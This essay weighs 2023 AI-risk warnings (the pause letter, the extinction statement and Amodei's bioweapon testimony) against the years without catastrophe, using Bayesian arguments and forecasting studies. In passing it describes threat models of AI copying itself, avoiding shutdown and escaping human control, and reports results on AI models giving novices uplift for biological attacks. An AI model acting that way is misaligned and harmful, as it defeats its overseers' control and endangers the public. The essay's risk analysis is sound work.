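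The letter's best-known backers said they had never expected an immediate pause. Six months after the letter, Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who is the institute's president, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause." His main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, and by that measure he was "overwhelmed by the success". He pointed to Senate hearings and a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk had already told a conference in France that he didn't think anyone would agree to the pause but wanted to recommend it for the record.

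Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* noted that Aguirre now spoke of "slowing down" AI, a subtle change from the letter's original goal of a pause. It also credited the letter with making deep fears about AI respectable. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the organisers were "virtue signaling" and had hurt their cause with the developers they needed to persuade.

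The letter failed to bring about a pause, though it did better as publicity. Neither result is evidence about the danger. Companies with competitors and investors would probably have kept going whether or not their next models were safe, and the institute had predicted that they might feel unable to stop. But the failure makes the later years without a catastrophe more informative, because if the labs had paused, the letter's defenders could have said that the pause prevented the harm.

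They could still credit regulation for the absence of a catastrophe. Aguirre, who organised the letter, listed President Biden's executive order on sharing safety tests, a declaration on AI safety signed by 28 countries, and the European Union's AI Act. But he also wrote that the most powerful systems were "still largely ungoverned", which counts against the idea that laws kept the world safe in the first year.

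### What a pause would have cost

Some critics thought the request was a bad idea even if the danger was real. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, argues in *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) that a pause would work only if every government and computer firm obeyed it. Each would have a strong reason to cheat, because it would expect to gain a military or business advantage, and nobody could force a large state to comply. A pause that did work would require worldwide surveillance of computing. Even Geoffrey Hinton criticized the letter, according to Fortune.

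The benefits a pause would have delayed are harder to estimate. If the labs had stopped for six months and then resumed at their old speed, every later model would have arrived six months late, and everyone would have lost half a year of whatever benefits those models bring. If the models speed up medical research, some patients would have died waiting. Aguirre answers that society can get most of the benefits from narrower systems that people can control. He does not estimate how much would be lost by relying on those systems.

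A fair judge of the request has to weigh this downside against the chance, as it looked in March 2023, that the next models were dangerous and that six months of safety work would have helped. A homeowner whose house did not burn down last year did not necessarily waste money on insurance. Critics may still point out that, in hindsight, a pause in 2023 would not have averted any catastrophe by 2026. At most, it could have left researchers better prepared for later models.

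### Whether the fears proved false

In the same post, IGP treats the letter as refuted. It says the letter called for a pause "before runaway AI destroyed humanity", and that three years later AI has spread and improved, "yet humans are still around". It adds that most doomers have retreated to claiming that AI will eliminate all jobs, though US unemployment was only 4.3%.

The account of a retreat is wrong, since the loss of all jobs was already the second of the letter's four questions. Talk of extinction had not stopped either. Three months after IGP's post, McKay (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of*, complained about yet another week of AI developers making "wild claims" that AI could kill the entire human race. But IGP is right about the main fact, which is that labs trained the more powerful systems without the safety rules the letter demanded,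 and more than three and a half years later no catastrophe had followed.

Bailey (2023) criticized the letter in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* only three months after it appeared, arguing from the record of earlier doomsayers. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell told Playboy that the odds were about three to one against humanity surviving to the end of the century, because of nuclear war. He thus gave survival a 25% chance, so humanity's survival to 2000 counted heavily against his forecast, with a likelihood ratio of 0.25 relative to a forecaster who gave extinction no chance.

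The 2023 letter can't be scored this way because it doesn't say when a catastrophe might happen. Suppose one signatory took "immediately" to imply a one-in-three chance of catastrophe within three years unless the labs paused. That forecast gave the actual outcome a probability of two in three, so its likelihood ratio against a forecast of no catastrophe is 0.67. The same three years don't count against a signatory who expected the danger in the 2030s. The letter had more than 27,000 signatories, most of whom saw the text only when the institute asked them to sign, and they never shared a single forecast that could be tested.

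Tegmark came closer to naming dates in his interview. He cited the forecasting site Metaculus, where people then expected artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across the board) in 2026 and a system far beyond human ability within another year. He was himself "very humble" about timing but thought it quite likely that such systems were very close. On those dates, the dangerous period would only just be starting at the end of 2026, so the quiet years before it are little evidence for or against what he feared most. He also expected "a lot of lesser disasters" before anything on the scale of extinction. That forecast is more useful to a critic, because a long run of years without serious accidents would count against it.

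One of the two smaller harms, the flood of untruth, has partly arrived, if the cheap machine-generated text that Jack Clark described in 2024 counts. The other, the automation of all jobs, has not happened, but no signatory had said it would by 2026. So the years without a catastrophe count against the letter's urgency, more so for readers who found it more urgent, but they do little to settle whether a more capable system would be dangerous.

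### An alarm for every new model

A critic could accept all this and still be suspicious because similar warnings keep coming. In 2019 OpenAI worried about GPT-2 and what would follow it. In 2023 the letter asked for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and a one-sentence statement on extinction followed two months later. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the most advanced AI. It was concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* reported that summer that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and other leaders also supported pacing development. In September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that "we must slow the pace", though McKay thought that none of Amodei's three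 proposed steps would slow development much on its own.

Each time a generation of models comes into use without causing a catastrophe, the people warning of one shift their warning to the next generation. It is natural to conclude that they are simply nervous.

Scott Alexander argued against this conclusion in "Against the Generalized Anti-Caution Argument", a December 2024 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2024). He imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor advises against taking 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor advises against each higher dose, and the patient takes 250 mg and later 500 mg without harm. The patient now regards the doctor as a fraud who has been wrong three times, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

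Alexander applies this to computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Safety advocates worry about models trained with 10²³ operations, then those trained with 10²⁴, and both kinds turn out to be safe. When they worry about 10²⁵, people call them oversensitive. He thinks this is a mistake, because someone who says that something may happen now, and will happen eventually, is not proved wrong each time it doesn't.

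The doctor's record is better than it looks. He never said that 100 mg would kill anyone. If he put the risk at 5% each time, three harmless doses were the most likely result by his own estimate. Alexander is right that it is a mistake to count these warnings as three failures.

### What Alexander's readers objected

The best objection came from a reader who asked what happens if the doctor is wrong. If the drug is harmless at any dose, how much would the patient have to take, and how many times, before the doctor should admit it? Alexander's story doesn't address this, because he decided in advance that the patient would die. Excusing every failed alarm protects people whose warnings are mistaken as well as those whose warnings are correct.

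Readers also complained that he had assumed what he needed to prove. Almost any substance is deadly in a large enough dose, and the elderly Fidel Castro, another of his examples, was certain to die some day. But the two sides dispute whether AI becomes catastrophic at any level of ability. One reader compared the people giving warnings to an economist who predicts a recession every year, and who deserves no credit for eventually being right.

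Several objections concerned whether risk rises as AI systems get larger. Practice in controlling one generation of AI might help people control the next, so the risk need not grow with size. Another reader replied that a tenfold increase might matter more than the difference between monkeys and humans. Some, like Tegmark, expected smaller accidents to come first and give warning. One reader suggested that a prediction probably isn't coming true if the same person keeps making it, but that perhaps it is getting closer if the number of people making it grows from one to two to ten.

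By that last test, the 2026 calls look somewhat better than repetition, because neither Altman nor Amodei had signed the 2023 letter, and Amodei wrote that he had become convinced only "over the last few months". But people can also become alarmed because alarm is fashionable, and both men run companies that might gain from rules their competitors must follow.

Someone defending Alexander asked the critics to link to any prediction of AI danger that had proved false, and complained of seeing only assertions. A reader who took neither side said that claims about everyday harms had held up fairly well, but compared the claims about superhuman AI to the Second Coming, whose date no one knows. This assessment seems about right for the pause letter too.

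### A danger hidden in one of eight steps

Someone who gives a warning can work out exactly when to concede if they say beforehand where the danger might lie. Suppose they give an 80% chance that one of the next eight tenfold increases in computation will cross a threshold above which models can cause a catastrophe. They think each increase is equally likely to cross it, so each has a 10% chance. The remaining 20% is the chance that no such threshold exists. Labs then make the increases one at a time.

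Falk and colleagues posed the same problem with a lost letter that has an 80% chance of being in one of eight desk drawers. The mathematics website behind Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* gives a shortcut for solving it. Add two imaginary drawers, which stay locked, to stand for the 20% chance that the letter is elsewhere. There are now ten equally likely places. After *n* empty drawers, 10 − *n* places are left, and 8 − *n* of them are in the real desk. For the threshold this gives:

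chance that the threshold still lies ahead = (8 − *n*) ÷ (10 − *n*)

chance that the next increase is dangerous = 1 ÷ (10 − *n*)

| Safe increases so far | Chance that the threshold still lies ahead | Chance that the next increase is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 2 | 75% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 6 | 50% | 25% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |
| 8 | 0% | no increases left |

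After two safe increases, belief in the threshold has dropped from 80% to 75%, while the chance that the next step is the dangerous one has risen from 10% to 12.5%. Both numbers are right, as they were for the crackers in Greene's story. The increases eliminated two of the ten places, both where the danger might have been. The harmless possibility now accounts for two of the eight remaining places instead of two of ten, and each place where the danger might still be is one of eight instead of one of ten.

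People find this hard to see. Falk and colleagues gave such problems to 61 students. Only 12 correctly said which way both chances move, and none got the numbers right. In 43 of 122 answers, students worked as if the overall chance never changed. One wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Someone who warns of a threshold and is exactly as sure of it after six safe increases as before the first makes the same mistake. Nine students made the opposite mistake and said the chance for the next drawer falls. A critic who infers from the safe steps in the table that the next step must be safer makes that one.

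That critic may be right under other assumptions, though. Suppose there is no hidden threshold, and either every increase carries a separate 20% risk or none carries any, with both possibilities equally likely. The first step has a 10% risk, as before. After two safe steps, the chance that the increases are risky at all falls to 39%, and the risk of the next step falls to 7.8%. The risk falls because each safe step is evidence that all the increases are safe, whereas in the threshold case it only rules out one possible location for the threshold.

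The more a warning was about the very next models, the more their safety counts against it. If half of the 80% lay in the first two increases, each of those steps had a 20% risk, which would be a good reason to call for an immediate pause. Once both have passed safely, belief in the threshold should fall to 67%, and the risk of the next step to 11%.

If the danger is spread evenly across the eight increases, belief falls slowly at first. It reaches 50% after six safe increases and 33% after the seventh, then drops to zero after the eighth. A more confident warner's belief falls later and more sharply. Someone who began at 99% would still be at 93% after seven safe increases and would then have to drop to zero. Critics will find that maddening, and they have reason to, but the warner must concede completely at a point everyone knows in advance. A warner who then suspects a threshold further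 on is making a new claim and needs new evidence for it.

This reasoning works only if the range is fixed in advance. If the warner says after every safe step that the danger lies in the *next* eight steps, belief stays at 80% no matter how many steps prove safe. A range stated in terms of what models can do would also be more reliable than one stated in computation. The institute called computation a good proxy for a model's power, but Tegmark expected developers to get the same abilities from far less of it. If he was right, an amount of computation that was safe in 2023 might not be safe later. The letter's signatories drew a line at GPT-4 but gave no upper limit, in computation or ability, at which they would admit they had been wrong.

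## The 2023 statement on extinction, a warning with no date

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed the statement, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and several people who wrote the field's standard textbooks. Signatories from outside the field included Bill Gates and a former president of Estonia. The centre noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that leaders from Meta had not signed.

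The statement is easy to agree with because it gives no date, no probability and no account of how AI would kill everyone. Someone who puts the chance of extinction this century at 1% could sign it alongside someone who puts it at 80%. The press release made a stronger claim in its headline, which put the risk itself "on scale with nuclear war". In the release, Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, also made clear that he was worried about "future AIs", which nobody had built in 2023.

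A few years without a catastrophe can count against the odds and dates that signatories and other researchers have given elsewhere, but not against the statement itself, which is only about priorities.

### The estimates behind the signatures

In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. People could hold that policy view while assigning very different odds to extinction.

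For odds with dates, the best recent source is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute studies how well people predict things. In May and June 2026 it asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The experts answered for a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and for one in which it by then matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. These are the median answers:

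| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Some researchers at the leading labs are far more worried. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several estimates alongside Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% but gave no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Paul Christiano, a longtime safety researcher, gave no number but saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

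The signatories' own figures are mostly older. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 10–20% for Hinton, 20% for Bengio, 10–25% for Amodei and more than 80% for Hendrycks. By contrast, it lists less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when the statement appeared. These numbers do not all measure the same thing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's as the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which people might survive. Most of the figures in the list also have no end date.

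In the most widely cited survey, run in October 2023, the research group AI Impacts also set no time limit when it asked researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, from 1,321 people. A version of the question limited to the next hundred years produced a mean of 14.4%.

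Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, refused to take part in the survey. He told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions assumed the doomers' perspective. AI Impacts concedes in its *FAQ* that answers shift with the wording, so it asks the question in several ways. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) let researchers name their own worries and found that their concerns were more immediate. Only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry, and it did not make the top ten, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*.

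These results are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something that is already happening. But the 5% is a rough estimate, and critics are right to object when people quote it as a measurement.

### How far a quiet period moves them

By the earlier calculation, three years without a catastrophe should lower a 14.4% risk spread evenly over a century to 14.0%. If the risk grows as AI systems become more capable, the drop is smaller. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected the most capable systems to come later. Katja Grace and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that respondents gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

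The expert panel's table shows that learning how fast AI is improving should change such estimates far more than learning that no catastrophe has happened yet. If progress is rapid and 2030 arrives without a catastrophe, the 10% risk by 2100 should fall to about 9.1%. If progress is slow, the risk is 2%.

Williams's estimate is an exception because it has a date. Williams gave humanity a 30% chance of still being here in September 2029 if there is no regulation and no slowdown, while a complete sceptic would give 100%. Survival under those conditions would count heavily against the forecast. If governments do regulate, though, nobody will be able to score it, because its condition will not have been met.

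### The charge that nobody can test it

Critics see this lack of exposure as the main fault of extinction warnings. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) divides the risks of AI into two levels. Job losses, biased output and the concentration of computing power are observable, so researchers can measure them and disprove claims about them. The second level, the danger of a superintelligence with the wrong goals, is speculative. El Louadi traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that machines designing better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". El Louadi concludes that the absence of such an explosion sixty years later "demands a Bayesian update" towards scepticism about a catastrophe soon.

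The complaint that nothing could count against the danger conflicts with the complaint that sixty years have passed without an explosion. If those years count as evidence against the danger, people can test the claim.

Critics are right that the statement by itself can't be tested. However long humanity survives, a believer can say that extinction is still to come. If it does come, nobody will be left to confirm that the warning was correct.

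Most of the sixty years are no evidence against Good's forecast, because his process starts only when a machine is better than people at designing machines, and for most of the period no computer came close to that. The last few years are more relevant to a forecast of an explosion in the near future. El Louadi points out that by then labs were spending enormous sums, people rather than models had devised every major advance, and performance had improved smoothly, with no sudden leap.

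El Louadi's evidence ends in November 2025, however, and some of it has become less convincing since. By October 2026, OpenAI was announcing AI results in mathematics that made mathematicians fear for their profession. El Louadi also cites MMLU, a popular test of knowledge, on which gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose. But scores on that test cannot exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

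Defenders of the statement can also point to its comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Nobody knows the date of the next pandemic or nuclear war, and few people think governments should ignore either until somebody names one. Hendrycks observed in the press release that the public had given pandemics little thought before COVID-19. This is a fair answer to the complaint about dates, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence, because diseases and atomic bombs have already killed large numbers of people, whereas the case for extinction by AI rests mainly on argument.

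### When missing evidence counts

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes a case for near-certain doom. After the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog found that case unconvincing, readers of the web forum LessWrong argued about how much it should matter that the evidence is missing.

One defender of the book thought it a mistake to count inconclusive evidence for an idea as evidence against it. Suppose somebody had claimed, before there were telescopes, that the planets were other worlds with moons, and had supported this with a muddled argument. A listener who gave the idea a 1% chance beforehand would still give it about 1%, disbelieving it because it seemed unlikely from the start and not because the argument was bad. Another reader answered that a book by a leading expert ought to contain the best evidence available, so if it fails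 to convince, that is a reason to doubt the thesis.

The defender then conceded that missing evidence does count against a hypothesis when the hypothesis predicts that the evidence should exist. If a theory of AI doom implied that every model as large as Anthropic's Claude would be an obvious sociopath, well-behaved models of that size would refute it. In the defender's view, the book's thesis does not imply this, and its supporters expect agreement to be hard to reach before the dangerous systems arrive.

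How much the lack of a clear demonstration so far should count against the warning depends mostly on the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable that lack is if the danger is real with how probable it is if the danger is not. Suppose someone gives extinction by AI a 10% chance, and thinks a real danger had a 40% chance of producing a clear demonstration by now and an unreal one had none. With no demonstration, they should lower their estimate to about 6%. If they thought a real danger would give no sign until the end, they should stay at 10%, but then they also can't count every worrying experiment as evidence of the danger.

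The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is worried about AI, has noticed people doing this. In 2018 he overheard someone say they would accept experimental results as grounds for concern but only theoretical arguments as grounds for comfort, which Carlsmith said is not how evidence works.

### Carlsmith's argument for worrying early

Carlsmith's essay "Predictable updating about AI risk" (2023) is mainly about the opposite failing. After GPT-4 came out, he saw that many people who tried it became more worried, as he did, even though they had expected AI to improve. He asks why they waited to see the model before becoming more worried if they could have predicted it.

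His reasoning rests on a rule of probability: a person's belief today should equal the average of the beliefs they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose someone thinks it 80% likely that a future model, GPT-6, will be frighteningly clever. If it is, they will give AI doom a 50% chance, and if it isn't, 10%. Their probability today should be:

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

If they say 10% today because GPT-6 feels far away, they are leaving out something they already expect to learn.

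The rule also limits how much people can expect to change their minds. The probability someone gives an event has at most a one in ten chance of ever rising tenfold. A sceptic who puts extinction at 1% must therefore see at most a 10% chance that future evidence will raise that to 10%. Some sceptics say they will take the danger seriously once there is a paper in *Nature*, or once the experts are alarmed. If such a paper has a 10% chance of appearing and would take them above 1%, they should already be above 0.1%. Similarly, a pessimist who is 99.99% sure of extinction must be at least 99% sure that nothing will ever bring them down to 99%.

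Carlsmith found the mistake in his own work. In 2021 he estimated a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by then. Together these estimates implied that, if he saw a machine more capable than any human, he would be about 92% sure that things would be fine. He did not expect to feel that confident, and he soon more than doubled his estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

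Carlsmith raises a good objection to his own argument. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will shoot up once they are on board, but this is no reason to raise it beforehand. Expecting to be frightened is a reason to worry now only for someone who trusts the judgement they will have when frightened. Carlsmith mostly trusts his, because his future self will know more about the machines. A sceptic who doesn't trust theirs can consistently decide in advance to discount the alarm. So the argument cannot establish that AI is dangerous, but it does rule out being relaxed today while planning to defer to one's worried future self.

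### Two rivers

Years without a catastrophe are evidence that people can foresee. Carlsmith suggests that people should usually expect new evidence to move them towards the truth, so someone who thinks AI is safe should expect to become calmer over time. A reader objected by describing a boat on a river that may have a waterfall. Each mile without one makes a waterfall less likely, but if there is one at the very end, the traveller's estimate has been moving away from the truth for the whole journey.

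If the traveller gives a waterfall a 50% chance and thinks it equally likely to be in any of the next ten miles, the chance falls to 9% after nine calm miles. Even if the waterfall is in the tenth mile, the traveller was right, on the evidence available, to feel safer after each calm mile. Defenders of the extinction statement can take some comfort from this, because the first nine miles would be calm even if there were a waterfall in the tenth. Critics should take more, because ten out of every eleven such journeys that are calm for nine miles end safely.

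Carlsmith's essay uses a different river example, which he got from Katja Grace. The traveller is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is none, a sign after one mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8% at first. After a mile without a sign, it rises to 10%. The traveller could foresee that the risk would probably rise but had no reason to start at 10%, because there was a 20% chance that the sign would appear and cut the risk to zero.

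For AI, the reassuring sign would be a long stall in progress. Someone who thought a stall was fairly likely should worry a little more each year AI keeps improving, even if nobody gets hurt. But the lack of a stall justifies only a limited increase. If the traveller's estimate jumps from 8% to 50% after not seeing the sign, either they have seen something else they did not expect or they misjudged the river at the start.

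### Nobody observes their own extinction

Some defenders go further and say that humanity's survival is no evidence of safety at all, since nobody would be alive to observe extinction. This selection effect is easiest to follow with many planets. Suppose 100 planets have people on them, and over some long period a disaster strikes one in five. Where it strikes, it kills everyone nine times out of ten.

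1. The disaster strikes 20 planets and misses 80.
2. On 18 of the 20 everyone dies, and on the other two some people survive.
3. That leaves historians on 82 planets, and only two of these have the disaster in their records.
4. If the historians pool their records, they will put its frequency at 2 in 82, or 2.4%. The true figure is 20%.

In general, if *P* is the chance that the disaster strikes and *Q* the chance that it then kills everyone, the share of surviving planets with the disaster in their past is:

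*P* × (1 − *Q*) ÷ (1 − *P* × *Q*)

The error is larger for deadlier disasters. When *Q* is 1, the estimate is zero, however common the disaster is. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described this in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), which deals with asteroid impacts, giant volcanic eruptions and exploding stars. Scientists estimate how often these occur from traces in the Earth's past.

Years without an AI catastrophe are some evidence that the risk is low, because survival is more likely when it is. Suppose the risk of extinction over a period is either 1% or 50%, and the two seem equally likely beforehand. Out of 100 planets of each kind, 99 of the safer ones and 50 of the more dangerous ones will still have people at the end. A survivor who doesn't know which kind of planet they live on should put the chance that it is a safer one at 99 in 149, or 66%.

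A defender may reply that survivors would find themselves alive on either kind of planet, so their survival is not evidence for either kind. Philosophers often answer with the case of a prisoner who faces a large firing squad and hears every rifle miss. The prisoner could only have observed surviving, but still has an excellent reason to suspect that the soldiers missed on purpose.

The defender's reply is more plausible for disasters in the distant past, because without a long run of luck there might never have been any humans to ask the question. With AI, people were already asking before the danger arrived. Anyone who read the extinction statement in May 2023 could wonder whether humanity would still exist at the end of 2026, and the answer could have been no. When it turned out to be yes, they learned something about the risk, and ordinary arithmetic is enough to work out how much. The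 selection effect is a good reason not to treat an empty record of extinctions as proof that the risk is zero, but it doesn't justify ignoring the quiet years.

The effect also doesn't apply to catastrophes that leave survivors. If the disaster in the example killed one person in ten, all 100 planets would still have historians, 20 planets would have records of it, and the historians' estimate would be right. The same goes for a loss of control over AI that left people alive to notice it. So the effect can't explain the absence of most of the harms that forecasters expect to see first. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event happens at all, the panel thought it had an even chance of coming by 2035. If the 2030s and 2040s pass without one,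 the experts will have been too pessimistic.

### A worried camp and a sceptical camp

If survival is such weak evidence, other evidence might settle the matter sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for some in a study it ran in April and May 2023 and published in 2024 as *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The study brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, and the other two were experts on the subject. The worried participants were all experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism movement and through staff at Open Philanthropy, the charity that paid for the study.

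The participants spent eight weeks reading, debating online and on video calls, and forecasting the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that would keep the population below a million, or the economy tiny, for a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

| Median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
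|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The two groups hardly moved towards each other, even though each understood the other's case well enough to summarise it. Both thought AI would probably beat humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90% and the worried group at 88%. They differed over what would happen next. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps, while the worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

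The two groups gave similar forecasts for the next thousand years. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm in that time, such as extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery, and the worried group saw a 40% chance. Much of their disagreement is therefore about timing, and the extinction statement gives no date.

The institute also asked both groups to find questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would make the sceptics more concerned, because they trusted demonstrations more than theory, while the worried participants would become somewhat less worried if nobody found these abilities. But for the typical pair,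 the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

Reaching 2030 without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence against the worried group's forecast. If their 20% risk is spread evenly from 2023 to 2100, they would have given about a 98% chance of no catastrophe by 2030. The sceptics would have given almost 100%. Someone who started out giving each forecast a 50% chance of being right would still be very close to 50% in 2030. If the whole century passed without a catastrophe, that person would give the worried group's forecast a 44% chance and the sceptics' forecast 56%.

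Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk since GPT-4. If they were right, the warnings had already helped make a catastrophe less likely.

### Whether accurate forecasters worry less

If people who predict the near future well tend to agree about extinction, others might be able to trust their view of it. The institute could check this using its 2022 tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. By mid-2025, the institute knew the answers to 38 of them.

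The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no meaningful correlation between a person's accuracy on those questions and their view of the long-term risks, so neither sceptics nor worriers can appeal to a better record. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Individual members of both groups did no better than a simple rule that the current trend would continue.

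Both groups underestimated progress in AI itself, but the superforecasters did so by more. On four tests of AI ability, they had given the results that occurred an average chance of 9.7%, while the experts had given them 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. But the experts overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air by more than the superforecasters did, which suggests that some of the experts' success on AI came from a general optimism about technology.

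Carlsmith's rule limits how much a surprise like the gold medal should change a person's beliefs. If they gave an event a 2.3% chance, seeing it happen can multiply the probability they assign to anything else by at most 1 ÷ 0.023, or about 43. A superforecaster who had put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 0.12% could therefore justify raising it to at most 5.2%, and only if a catastrophe could not happen without a gold medal by that date. A sceptic who thinks clever machines will be easy to control has much less reason to change their estimate. But someone who was confident because they expected AI to arrive slowly should have grown more worried in the years up to 2025, even though no catastrophe occurred.

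## The 2023 Senate testimony on biological weapons

On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might help many more people carry out large biological attacks. His warning was narrower than the extinction statement, which he had also signed and which gave no timeframe. The three years ended in July 2026, so his testimony is one of the few grave warnings about AI whose timeframe has passed.

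### What Amodei told the senators

*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) groups AI risks by when Amodei expected them: bias and misinformation were already present, the misuse of science, above all biology, would come next, and the loss of control over autonomous systems would come later. He called the threats of the next two to three years "extraordinarily grave".

Amodei's evidence was a six-month study by Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts. Some steps in using biology to cause harm require specialist knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks, and the researchers examined whether AI could supply it. The models of 2023 could do so for some steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from the pace of progress, Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that the models of 2025 or 2026 could supply "all the missing pieces" if nobody had set up "appropriate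 guardrails and mitigations" by then. This could greatly widen the range of people technically capable of a large attack.

In his testimony, Amodei forecast that models might be able to supply all the missing knowledge by July 2026. He also warned that attacks would become a greater danger if nobody took precautions. He did not predict that an attack would take place, and he was not certain that models would gain the ability. If by "substantial risk" he meant 30%, then even if models completely failed to gain it, the likelihood ratio would be 0.7 between him and a forecaster who gave it no chance.

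He described the study only in outline and offered senators the details in private. That was sensible given the subject, but it meant the public could not judge how good the evidence was.

### Exams and novices at computers

By the time the two years were up, models could answer many hard virology questions. In April 2025 researchers published the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions about practical problems in virology labs. Clark, in *Import AI 410*, reported that specialists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas. OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the specialists. Newer models have scored higher. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam scored 52% on the text-only questions, tying for third among 13 models, while human experts scored 21.1%.

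The comparison is a little unfair to the humans. The test's makers removed any question that more than two-thirds of the experts they tried it on could answer, which partly explains the experts' low scores.

People who lack a model's knowledge also have to be able to get it from the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked on difficult problems at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with access to several AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give.

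This is good evidence that AI can give beginners answers that used to require training. But only ten of the participants took the written tests, and some participants had experience evaluating language models, which most would-be attackers would lack.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Critics of the biological warnings say that exams test knowledge rather than the laboratory skill an attack requires. A person can know what a procedure requires and still ruin it, because laboratory work depends on practice and on noticing when something looks wrong. Delip Rao had made a similar point about GPT-2 when he said that writing quality rarely limits a disinformation campaign. If knowledge is not the main obstacle to a biological attack, a model that supplies it won't make much difference.

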